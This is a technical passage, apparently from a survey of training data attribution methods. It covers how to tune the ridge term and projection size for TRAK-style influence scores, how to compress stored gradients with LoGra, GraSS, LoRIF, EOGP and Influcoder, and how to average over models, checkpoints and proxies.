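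Part of the failure at 8,192 may simply be due to having fewer training examples than projected dimensions, which leaves ΦᵀΦ without an inverse unless a ridge term is added. Wang, Deng and colleagues may have had only 5,000 examples, since Hu and colleagues took their datasets from the same software library and had 5,000 in each.

### Choosing the ridge term without retraining

Hu and colleagues found that choosing λ to minimise the projection error favours large values, because a strong ridge term makes the score insensitive to projection regardless of how good the score is. The LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ.

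Too large a ridge term removes information that attribution needs. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) split the inverse-curvature calculation by level of curvature and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for a good LDS. They also raised the LDS of an ensemble from 0.25 to 0.6 on a convolutional network by replacing a common layer-by-layer approximation of the inverse with a more accurate calculation. If the ridge term suppresses low-curvature directions, a projection can therefore reproduce the ridge-regularized score almost perfectly and still predict retraining badly.

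The direct way to tune λ is to compute the LDS for several values, but that requires retrained networks. Skipping the search can be costly. In one of Wang, Deng and colleagues' tests, increasing λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of a standard influence function, and the best settings differed between datasets. They therefore developed an indicator that needs only the trained model. Let C be the projected curvature matrix and φ a query's projected gradient, and compute

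tⱼ = φᵀ(C + λI)⁻ʲCφ for j = 1, 2, 3, and ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is very large, the inverse multiplies all directions by nearly the same number, and ξ is close to 1. If λ is very small, the inverse magnifies low-curvature directions far more than the others, and ξ is usually low. The rule is to choose the λ for which the average ξ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5.

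Suppose the query's squared gradient along each of the four directions in the table above equals that direction's eigenvalue, as it does for an average training example when C is the empirical Fisher matrix. Then ξ is 0.20 at λ = 0.001, 0.43 at λ = 0.01 and 0.77 at λ = 0.1, so the rule gives λ = 0.01.

The theory supports this rule only in part. Wang, Deng and colleagues proved, under some technical assumptions, that a version of the LDS rises as λ increases from zero. It keeps rising as long as a second quantity stays above ξ, but computing that quantity requires retraining networks. Wang, Deng and colleagues replaced it with the constant 0.5 because that worked in their experiments. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since ξ changes steeply with λ in that range.

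Tests of the rule covered six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music. Five used a projection size of 512 or 4,096, and one used no projection. For both TRAK and an influence function based on the empirical Fisher matrix, the chosen λ generally gave a much better LDS than λ = 0 and was often close to the best value. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, such as the median, did not work consistently. The tests measured only the LDS, so the rule might not choose the best λ for finding the top ten proponents.

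### A tuning procedure

Copying λ from another paper is risky because the effect of a given value depends on how the code scales the gradients. The experiments in *GUDA* (2026), which attribute the outputs of diffusion models, use 32,768 coordinates with λ = 100 for TRAK and λ = 1,000 for a variant called D-TRAK, and also try values ten times smaller and ten times larger. These values are much larger than the 0.01 that suits some influence functions, but the difference could come from scaling. If the code does not divide the random matrix by √k, ΦᵀΦ becomes k times larger, and summing over n examples instead of averaging makes it another n times larger. With n = 50,000 and k = 32,768, the two choices together change the scale by a factor of about 1.6 billion.

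The following procedure extends the two stages that Hu and colleagues recommend, which are to choose λ at a large k and then find how small k can be:

1. Divide the random matrix by √k and the curvature matrix by n, so that a given λ means roughly the same thing at every projection size.
2. Project the gradients once, with the largest k that storage allows. If the entries of the random matrix are independent, the first k′ coordinates multiplied by √(k/k′) form a valid smaller projection, so trying a smaller size does not require new gradients.
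3. Compute the eigenvalues of the projected curvature matrix. Try values of λ from about a millionth of the largest eigenvalue up to the largest eigenvalue, in steps of a factor of ten.
4. If the ensemble's networks were trained on known random subsets, keep some of them out of the scoring and choose the λ with the highest LDS on those. Otherwise, choose the λ whose average ξ is closest to 0.5.
5. Calculate the effective dimension at the chosen λ. Hu and colleagues found that a k of 10 to 100 times this number was enough, so an effective dimension of 200 would call for 2,000 to 20,000 coordinates.
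6. Score a few queries again with the same network and a new random matrix, and compare the rankings.

Step 6 measures the projection error on the user's own data, which is more informative than a worst-case bound. *Bootstrap Error Estimation and Sketch-Size Selection for Sketched Ridge Regression* (2026) gives a more formal check for ordinary ridge regression. It estimates the error in the fitted coefficients after drawing a particular projection, then uses the estimates to choose k from a set of candidates.

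Some symptoms point to a particular setting:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The LDS falls as k increases | λ is too small | Tune λ again at the larger k |
| A new random matrix changes the ranking a lot | k is too small for this λ | Increase k or average over more networks |
| Training examples score no higher against themselves than against unrelated examples | k is too small | Increase k |
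| The effective dimension is close to k | k is too small for this λ | Increase k, or increase λ if the LDS allows it |
| The ranking is almost the same as with plain inner products of gradients | λ is too large | Reduce λ |

Tong and colleagues found in simulations that self-scores deteriorate as k shrinks. They divided the 5th percentile of the self-scores by the 95th percentile of the scores between unrelated examples, so a ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap. The ratio was 1.42 when k was three quarters of the number of parameters, 0.89 at a quarter and 0.42 at a tenth.

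An effective dimension close to k is a warning that the true value may be much larger, because the projected curvature matrix has only k eigenvalues and its effective dimension cannot exceed k. When λ is far above every eigenvalue, the scores rank examples in almost the same order as TRAK without its inverse matrix, a version that failed on CIFAR-2.

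## Computing and storing gradients for large models

TRAK's projection step is hard to run on a large model because both the random matrix and the projected gradients can exceed the available memory. For a language model with 300 million parameters and a projection to 1,024 numbers per gradient, the random matrix has about 307 billion entries and would fill 1.2 TB at four bytes each. TRAK's GPU code generates each block of random entries when needed, multiplies it by the matching part of the gradient and discards it, so it never stores the full matrix. Reusing the random seed reproduces the same matrix, so new queries get the same projection as the training examples.

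Generating the projection matrix on the fly saves memory but not arithmetic. Computing a gradient takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, while a dense projection to *k* numbers takes 2*k* operations per parameter. For a document of 512 tokens, that is roughly 3,072 operations per parameter for the gradient and 8,192 for a projection to 4,096 numbers. A projection to 65,536 numbers needs over 40 times as much arithmetic as the gradient. The GPU also has to hold each full gradient until the projection is done. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) puts this at 32 GB per example for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a GPU with 80 GB of memory can't process many examples at once.

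### How large a gradient store gets

For TrackStar, Chang and colleagues traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model to C4, a web-text collection of 365 million documents and 160 billion tokens. They kept 65,536 numbers per document. At two bytes per number, the store takes

365 million × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 48 TB.

The text would take 0.64 TB at four bytes per token, so the projected gradients take about 75 times as much space as the text. Without projection, each gradient would take 16 GB, and the store would take 5.8 million TB.

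Disk space is still cheaper than computing the gradients again for every batch of queries. In 2024, Choe and colleagues put the hourly price on Amazon's cloud at about $0.03 for a terabyte of storage and $4 for an A100. At those prices, storing 48 TB costs $1.44 an hour, well under half the price of one A100. Reading the stored gradients is the more serious problem. An exact search reads all of them for each new batch of queries, and reading 48 TB from a disk at 5 GB a second takes 2.7 hours. Storing less data therefore saves space and speeds up queries.

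### LoGra: projecting before the gradient exists

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a matrix of weights W. In the backward pass, each layer receives a vector δ that holds the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. For one token, the gradient of W is the outer product δxᵀ, a table of every entry of δ times every entry of x. For a whole document, it is the sum over tokens:

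G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ.

Choe and colleagues used this structure to project the gradient without ever forming it. Their method, LoGra, replaces the one enormous random matrix with two small ones per layer, P_in for the inputs and P_out for the backward signals:

1. In the forward pass, multiply each token's input x by P_in, which might shorten it from 4,096 numbers to 64.
2. In the backward pass, multiply each δ by P_out, which shortens it in the same way.
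3. Take the outer product of the two short vectors and add up the results over the tokens. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for the layer.

The result is exactly P_out G P_inᵀ, the full gradient projected from both sides. For example, let x = (1, 2), δ = (3, 1), P_in = (1, 1) and P_out = (1, −1). The projected vectors are P_in x = 1 + 2 = 3 and P_out δ = 3 − 1 = 2, and their product is 6. The full gradient G = δxᵀ has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Applying P_in adds across each row to give 9 and 3, and applying P_out subtracts 3 from 9, which also gives 6.

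For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a document of 512 tokens, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Full gradient, then dense projection | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the random matrices | 68.7 billion | 0.5 million |
| Memory for them at four bytes each | 275 GB | 2 MB |
| Gradient entries held per document | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| Multiplications per document | 77 billion | 0.27 billion |

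A factorized projection like this has weaker theoretical guarantees than a dense one with the same number of coordinates, but LoGra makes it practical to use many more coordinates. LoGra also needs little new code. The user attaches three small layers to each linear layer, with P_in first, a 64 × 64 matrix of zeros in the middle and the transpose of P_out last. The zeros keep the model's output unchanged, and the ordinary gradient of the middle matrix is the projected gradient. Chang and colleagues point out that the two-sided projection appeared before LoGra, in the 2020 TracIn paper. TrackStar uses it too.

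LoGra estimates the curvature matrix separately for each layer and ignores interactions between layers. With 4,096 coordinates per layer, each matrix takes 67 MB. A single matrix covering 200 such layers would take 2.7 TB.

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC, an influence function that does not project gradients. EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature using one matrix for the inputs and one for the backward signals, then corrects the eigenvalues. In retraining tests on two small image classifiers and the small language model GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than the other methods that use one trained model. They also tried replacing the random matrices with the leading principal directions of the inputs and backward signals. This helped on images but not on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for large models.

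Their largest test applied LoGra to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, on one A100 GPU. The stored gradients took up 3.5 TB, and building the store would take about 59 hours at the measured speed. LoGra then scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training passages a second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, which had to recompute the training gradients. At these rates, scoring all the training passages for 256 queries would take under two hours with LoGra and 11,300 hours with EK-FAC.

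This 6,500-fold speedup comes partly from scoring more queries at once. EK-FAC could fit only four queries in memory at a time, while LoGra handled 256. When both scored four queries at a time, LoGra was about 130 times faster. The 6,500-fold figure excludes the time spent building the store.

LoGra's 3.5 TB store takes 3,500 bytes per token of text. At that rate, a store for all of C4 would take more than 500 TB. LoGra kept up to 4,096 numbers for each layer, whereas TrackStar kept 65,536 for the whole model.

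### Faster projection through sparsity

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the arithmetic further by skipping most of the gradient. An example's gradient often contains many zeros, because activation functions such as ReLU switch off part of the network for each input. A dense projection multiplies these zeros anyway. GraSS uses a sparse version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection, which assigns each gradient coordinate a random output slot and a random sign, then adds the signed value to that slot. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0, −1, 2), the first coordinate goes to slot A with a plus sign, the third to slot B with a minus sign and the fourth to slot A with a minus sign. Slot A then holds 3 − 2 = 1, and slot B holds −(−1) = 1. Each nonzero coordinate takes one addition, regardless of the number of slots.

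Before this step, GraSS keeps only a random subset of the gradient's coordinates. It can also learn which coordinates to keep, so that inner products between the shortened gradients follow those between the full ones.

Hu and colleagues tested GraSS inside TRAK on CIFAR-2 and on a transformer trained on piano music. All the versions below keep 8,192 numbers per example, and the times cover only the compression:

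| Compression | LDS, CIFAR-2 | Seconds | LDS, music | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast projection from TRAK's code | 0.475 | 81.9 | 0.401 | 269.9 |
| Sparse projection alone | 0.475 | 17.5 | 0.386 | 21.3 |
| GraSS with a random subset | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
| Random subset alone | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-2, GraSS is about 200 times faster than TRAK's projection and lowers the LDS by 0.02. For the music model, the LDS falls three times as much, even though the random subset of coordinates was 16 times as large. Dropping coordinates seems safe only when a model has plenty of redundant parameters. Hu and colleagues say theory does not yet explain why the method works as well as it does.

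Putting the sparse projection directly inside LoGra makes LoGra slower, because its vectors are short and many GPU threads compete to write to the same few slots. On GPT-2, this combination took 137 seconds, compared with 22 for ordinary LoGra. FactGraSS, a version of GraSS for linear layers, avoids the problem by keeping 128 random entries of x and 128 of δ, forming their 128 × 128 outer product, and sparsely projecting those 16,384 numbers to 4,096. It took 6.3 seconds and had an LDS of 0.236, compared with 0.234 for LoGra.

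On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but it built the whole gradient store only about 18% faster because computing the gradients takes most of the time. Both methods save 4,096 numbers per layer, so their stores are the same size.

### Smaller stores

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced the size of the stored gradients. In one of their LoGra tests on GPT-2, reading stored gradients took 96% of the query time. A layer's projected gradient is a matrix whose rows tend to resemble one another, so a single column u times a single row vᵀ can approximate it. For a 64 × 64 matrix, LoRIF stores 64 + 64 = 128 numbers instead of 4,096. A rank-c version stores c columns and c rows and approximates the matrix more closely.

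The approximation is crude, since one column and one row captured only 30 to 38% of the squared size of the projected gradients on GPT-2. LoRIF makes up for this by projecting to a much larger matrix first. For one GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, it projects to a 192 × 768 matrix, which has 147,456 entries, and then stores one column and one row, or 960 numbers. Li and colleagues found that a larger projection usually helped more than a higher rank for the same amount of storage.

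A curvature matrix for 147,456 coordinates would take 87 GB for that one layer. LoRIF keeps only its r leading directions vⱼ, with curvatures eⱼ, and computes the score as

(1/λ) × [g · g′ − Σ eⱼ/(eⱼ + λ) × (vⱼ · g)(vⱼ · g′)],

where g and g′ are the projected gradients of the query and the training example. The score starts as a plain inner product. The sum then removes nearly all of the contribution from directions whose curvature is far above λ. With r = 4,096, the stored directions take 2.4 GB.

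The GPT-2 tests used 232,585 passages of Wikipedia text and 487 queries. Li and colleagues report storage in GiB, which are about 7% larger than GB:

| Method | LDS | Store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large projection | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium projection | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
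| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra, small projection | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1, smaller projection | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |

At the two smaller sizes, LoRIF is about as accurate as LoGra and uses roughly a ninth of the storage. At the largest size, it is more accurate but slower. Most of LoRIF's loss in accuracy relative to EK-FAC comes from the low-rank step. When Li and colleagues stored the full projected gradients and kept only the curvature shortcut, the LDS was 0.388, but storage grew to 2,298 GiB.

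They also tested single deletions by removing 50 passages one at a time from a training set of 1,024 and retraining with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

LoRIF's largest test used Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and all 3.8 million of its public fine-tuning examples. Retraining was infeasible, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured the rise in the probability of the model's answer. The probability rose 0.18% with LoGra's examples, using 1,815 GiB of storage and 1,088 seconds for 1,000 queries. With LoRIF's examples, it rose 0.26% using 334 GiB and 223 seconds, and 0.39% using 1,335 GiB and 844 seconds. This test shows only that the top-ranked examples are useful for one more training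 step, which is weaker evidence than an LDS. Li and colleagues tried only one LoGra setting on this model, so the size of LoRIF's advantage is uncertain.

Storing each coordinate less precisely also saves space. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) presents EOGP, a method that keeps one bit per coordinate. Suppose a shortened gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2). EOGP stores the signs (+, −, +, −) and the average size, 2. It keeps the query at full precision. For the query (1, 0, 2, 1), the exact inner product is 3 + 0 + 4 − 2 = 5, and the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0 + 2 − 1) = 4. Since a half-precision number takes 16 bits, the same space holds 16 times as many coordinates.

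One bit per coordinate works only if the coordinates have fairly similar sizes, so EOGP transforms them first. Multiplying each gradient by (H + λI)^−½ and then taking a plain inner product gives the same score as gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g′. The multiplication divides a gradient's component along each curvature direction by √(e + λ), where e is the curvature in that direction. Heo and colleagues proved that, when future queries are unknown, the best k linear coordinates to keep are those along the k leading principal directions of the rescaled training gradients. "Best" here means the smallest average squared error over the training examples, with the worst possible query of a fixed rescaled length chosen for each example.

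Computing those directions exactly would take far too much memory for a large model, so EOGP approximates them in each layer:

1. Use EK-FAC to find the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature, and rescale each gradient along them.
2. Use about 10,000 training examples to find the leading principal directions within that space, for example 2,048 of them.
3. Store the sign of each of the 2,048 coordinates and one average size.

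EOGP replaces the random projection with directions learned from the data, but a variant called EOGP-R keeps a random projection for the second step.

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 at equal storage, from 12 to 1,536 KB per example. With 96 KB, EOGP had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF had with 1,536 KB. Retraining without EOGP's top-ranked examples also damaged the model's predictions more than retraining without those chosen by the other compression methods. Storing the other methods' coordinates in one bit each does not give the same benefit. The correlation between one-bit and half-precision scores was 0.89 to 0.92 for EOGP, while for LoGra with random matrices it fell from 0.60 to 0.09 as the number of coordinates grew.

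The evidence from larger models is weaker. For the OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured only how closely each method's rankings agreed with EK-FAC, using 100 queries and 1,000 candidate examples. EOGP agreed best at equal storage, but it takes its directions from EK-FAC, so this test might favour it. LoGra and GraSS still agreed less closely when their gradients were rescaled with EK-FAC, so shared curvature is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS, but this relationship has not been tested at 32 billion parameters.

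EOGP's storage figures also leave out the space taken by its learned directions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, each example's gradient takes 116 KB instead of 62 GB, but the directions take another 481 GB, however many examples are stored. The stored gradients take more space than the directions only above about four million examples. Keeping 256 directions per layer instead of 2,048 cuts the space for directions to 60 GB.

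### Replacing gradients with a text encoder

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing a gradient for most of the training data. It computes gradients for a sample of texts and trains a small text encoder to reproduce the resulting rankings. The encoder turns each text into 512 numbers, and the cosine similarity between two texts' encodings predicts the similarity of their gradients. At two bytes per number, the encodings for all of C4 would fit in 0.37 TB.

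An encoder with 68 million parameters scored examples for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It was 35 times as fast as LoGra run on Qwen3-4B itself and 18 times as fast as LoGra run on a stand-in model with 1.7 billion parameters. Including the time to train it, the encoder took less total time than LoGra on the stand-in after about 25,000 examples.

The encoder learns from cosine similarities between gradients of small added adapter layers, with no curvature matrix, so at best it reproduces a simpler score than TRAK's. When tested on finding the training texts that express a given fact, it recovered 46% of them in the top 50, compared with 50% for LESS, which uses the adapter gradients directly. Kachler and colleagues ran no retraining tests. They report that accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text missing from the encoder's training, so an encoder trained on encyclopedia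 articles may be inaccurate on computer code.

### Comparing the methods

The storage column below gives figures for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, except for Influcoder, whose storage does not depend on model size.

| Method | Storage per example | Reported query time | Accuracy lost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 800 to 1,800 KB | 782 s for 1,000 queries on 2.2 million examples | LDS of 0.312 at best, against 0.394 for EK-FAC | 70 billion parameters |
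| FactGraSS | As LoGra for equal coordinates | As LoGra for equal coordinates | None against LoGra on GPT-2 at 4,096 coordinates per layer | 8 billion |
| LoRIF | 40 to 316 KB | 36 to 470 s on the same task as LoGra | LDS of 0.343 at best, against 0.394 for EK-FAC | 70 billion |
| EOGP | 58 KB, plus about 240 GB shared | 60 s for 100 queries on 1,000 examples, 32-billion model | LDS close to uncompressed K-FAC at 384 KB on GPT-2 | 32 billion |
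| Influcoder | 1 KB | 35 times as fast as LoGra per example | 46% of relevant texts found, against 50% for LESS | 4 billion |

K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. EOGP's 60 seconds includes loading its learned directions, which probably takes most of the time, so it is a poor basis for estimating how long a search over millions of examples would take.

Only some of these results are directly comparable. Hu and colleagues compared LoGra and FactGraSS on the same model with the same number of coordinates. Li and colleagues compared LoRIF and FactGraSS on GPT-2 at equal storage. At 16.6 GiB, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.207 and FactGraSS had 0.097. At 4.1 GiB, the scores were 0.139 and 0.053. Combining the two methods by adding a learned mask to LoRIF made its compression step 1.39 times as fast at 16.6 GiB with almost no change in LDS, but at 4.1 GiB it lowered the LDS from 0.139 to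 0.114.

Only the GPT-2 test by Heo and colleagues checks LoGra, GraSS, LoRIF and EOGP against retraining at equal storage. They wrote their own version of LoRIF and kept 256 curvature directions per layer, while the main GPT-2 tests by Li and colleagues used 2,048 to 16,384 on a much larger training set. A better-tuned LoRIF might narrow the gap. LDS values from different papers are not comparable, even when both use GPT-2, because the training data and procedures differ.

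For a large collection and a steady stream of queries, LoRIF has the best-tested combination of small storage and large scale, while EOGP looks more accurate per byte if the shared files fit. Both still require an initial pass over the training data. On Apertus-70B, building LoRIF's smaller store took 186 hours on two H200 GPUs, six hours more than LoGra's. Li and colleagues calculate that LoRIF's faster queries make up for those six hours after 25 batches of 1,000 queries. At the same build speed, the two GPUs would take about two years to process the 365 million documents of C4. Someone with a single batch of queries doesn't need a gradient store. Once the curvature matrix is ready, they can compute each training gradient, score it against all the queries and discard it.

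## Choosing how many models and checkpoints to average

Each network added to a TRAK ensemble requires another pass over the training data and another stored set of projected gradients, so 20 networks take about 20 times the computation and storage of one. Attribution accuracy rises quickly with the first few networks and then more slowly. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100.

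### Why one network is not enough

Networks that differ only in their random seed give different outputs, and no list of training examples can explain the difference. *MAGIC* splits the squared error of any prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the average output over seeds, and the variance of the outputs around that average. Better attribution can reduce only the squared gap.

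The seed also affects the scores themselves, because they come from one network's gradients. Vary and colleagues treat a network's scores as a signal that all networks share plus noise specific to that network. Let c be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal, both measured on summed scores for random subsets. Averaging M independent networks divides the noise variance by M, so

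LDS with M networks ≈ (LDS with unlimited networks) / √(1 + c/M).

Quadrupling the number of networks, M, nearly doubles the LDS while M is far below c, but more networks add little once M is well above c. Fitting this curve to the CIFAR-2 scores for one and five networks gives a c of about 33 and predicts an LDS of 0.48 for 100 networks, close to the measured 0.516. On the fitted curve, going from 10 to 20 networks adds about 0.07 to the LDS, and going from 100 to 200 adds 0.03.

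Networks may also differ in what they learn. Park and colleagues suggest that the kernels of independently trained networks hold non-overlapping information. One network might rely on fur texture and another on ear shape. A single network's gradients would then miss some training images that matter to the other.

Using scores from one run to decide which data to keep can be risky. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data with little apparent influence in one run may matter in the next, so deleting it can unexpectedly hurt performance.

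### Random halves and what the average describes

TRAK trains each network on a different random half of the data because its target is the datamodel weight, roughly the average effect of adding an example to a random subset. The leave-one-out formula estimates the effect for only one training set, so Park and colleagues average its estimates over many.

This matters most for redundant data, such as two near-duplicate photographs that raise an output by 1 if at least one is present. Removing either one alone from the full dataset changes nothing, so both should score 0. Each scores 0.5 when averaged over random halves of the dataset, and the two scores add up to 1, the true effect of removing both.

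In principle, each network should score only the half of the training set it was trained on, because the formula describes the removal of an example used in training. But Park and colleagues got slightly better results when every network scored the whole training set.

The averaged scores describe a training procedure. They predict how a new network would turn out on average if someone trained it the same way on different data. How much this reveals about any single network depends on the seed noise, which Vary and colleagues measured in three settings. From their ratios we can calculate how well a perfect prediction of the average would correlate with the outputs of single networks, one per subset:

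| Setting | Seed variance / subset variance | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 |
| QNLI, fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The average is a good guide to a single model for these fine-tuned models, but a poor one for the image classifier trained from scratch.

The average is therefore the wrong target for questions about one particular model, such as whether a certain document caused a released chatbot to reveal someone's address. *MAGIC* handles such questions by holding the seed and data order fixed. Its LDS for predicting the effect of removing a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. But each query takes three to five times as long as training the model. The method also requires a training run that responds smoothly to small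 changes in each example's weight, and many standard procedures don't.

An average can also hide an effect completely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples that drastically change the distribution of an outcome over training runs without necessarily changing its mean. For example, an output might always be 2 when a document is left out of training, but 0 in half the runs and 4 in the other half when it is included. The document's mean effect is then zero, even though it makes the output much less predictable.

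### What to average

TRAK averages the gap 1 − pᵢ and the regression term φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ separately across networks, then multiplies the two averages. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.499 this way, compared with 0.416 when they averaged the networks' complete scores.

TRAK averages the gaps and regression terms separately across models, mainly for numerical stability. Suppose four networks have gaps of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.37 on a training image, and regression terms of 3, 1, 2 and −2. Averaging the products gives −0.17, almost entirely because of the fourth network. Averaging the two factors separately gives 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, with equal weight on all four regression terms.

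Averaging the gaps 1 − pᵢ separately from the regression terms doesn't help if nearly every gap is zero. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, had this problem with networks whose logits were so large that many probabilities rounded to 1. The corresponding gaps and scores became zero, which drastically lowered the LDS. They therefore dropped the gaps and averaged only the regression terms.

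Park and colleagues also tried averaging the kernels, which are the networks' tables of gradient similarities. They extracted one set of features from the averaged kernel and applied the formula once. This gave an LDS of 0.120, barely better than a single network's. They conclude that an ensemble of kernel predictors approximates the trained model better than one predictor with an averaged kernel does.

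Part of this failure may have a simpler cause. Each network has 2,000 coordinates, so the averaged table for five or more networks can have 10,000 independent directions, as many as CIFAR-2 has training images. Without a ridge term, TRAK works badly when the number of directions gets close to the number of examples, so a tuned ridge term might narrow the gap. Until someone tests that, averaging the scores is the safer choice.

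### Early stopping and repeated checkpoints

Stopping training early makes each network cheaper. Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 networks and 1,000 coordinates:

| Epochs of training | LDS | Share of the 25-epoch LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

The last ten epochs of training add little, but one epoch is far too short. This fits the evidence that the after-kernel improves for much of training.

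Another option is to use several checkpoints from each run. With 4,000 coordinates and 100 checkpoints in total, the LDS on CIFAR-10 depended only weakly on how many runs supplied them:

| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 16 or 17 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |

Averaging over five training runs gives 93% of the LDS of averaging over 100, with a twentieth of the training. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, a starting point and a training subset, so averaging them can't remove the noise these cause. It still reduces projection noise, because each checkpoint has different gradients and its own random matrix.

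Checkpoints were less useful in a small test in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used a three-layer network and 5,000 MNIST images. Five checkpoints from one run had an LDS of 0.188, compared with 0.217 for three independent networks and 0.275 for five. A single run is evidently too few, even if five or ten are enough.

### Dropout and adapters

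Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Deng and colleagues kept it on while computing attribution scores, using different random masks to turn one trained network into many slightly different ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-2, five networks with repeated dropout had a higher LDS than 25 independent networks without it, with 80% less training.

Each mask also came with a new random projection, so Deng and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with new projections but no dropout:

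| Passes per network | LDS, 1 network | LDS, 3 networks | LDS, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 10, new projections only | 0.210 | 0.335 | 0.398 |
| 10, new projections and dropout | 0.249 | 0.399 | 0.457 |
| 25, new projections only | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25, new projections and dropout | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

With one network and ten passes, new projections alone account for about 70% of the improvement. A better projection size and ridge term might have produced much of that gain without extra passes. The benefit of new projections levels off after about ten passes, while dropout continues to help.

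Dropout reduces the amount of training needed, but not the gradient computation. Five networks with 25 masks each require 125 gradient passes over the data, five times as many as 25 ordinary networks. A variant uses dropout only for the gaps 1 − pᵢ, which need no gradients, and computes the regression term once per network. It was about as accurate as the full version and took roughly half the scoring time.

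For transformers, Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its frozen weights. They trained a music model with 13 million parameters on all the data for ten epochs, then trained each adapter on a random half for ten more. One model with three adapters matched the LDS of five independent models. Compared with those five, it took 78.4% less time to train and 60.5% less time to score, and had 79.6% fewer parameters in total. Scoring was faster partly because only the adapters needed gradients.

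The adapters share everything the base model learned in its first ten epochs, so their differences come mainly from later training. This shared training should matter less when attributing behavior to fine-tuning data if the base model is the same in every case. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this kind of ensemble, with several independently initialized adapters on one frozen language model, to choose fine-tuning data. Because its goal is data selection, it doesn't establish whether adapter ensembles predict the effects of retraining large models.

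### Small proxy models

If the model is too large to train repeatedly, we can compute the scores on a smaller proxy model trained on the same data. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with TRAK on image classifiers of different widths, using the scores from each to predict the outputs of the largest model. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the largest model. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller.

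An LDS of 0.21 is low, so errors that affect models of every size could be hiding some of the proxies' weakness. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate attribution method might show a different trade-off.

For language models, they tested a simpler requirement, that changing the training data should affect small and large models in the same way. They trained models on ten different text collections and compared their losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the 760-million-parameter target, had losses that closely tracked the target's on most test sets. The squared correlation was 0.99 on web text but 0.65 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Models trained with 370 times less computation than the target tracked it poorly on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

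A proxy doesn't need to be good at the task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, small models scored no better than chance, yet their losses still rose and fell with the target's. But these comparisons involve only ten whole datasets, and the effect of switching training data from Wikipedia to source code is much easier to track than the effect of one document.

Later studies transferred rankings of individual examples:

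- *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that proxies remain effective at a different scale if they share the target's general architecture.
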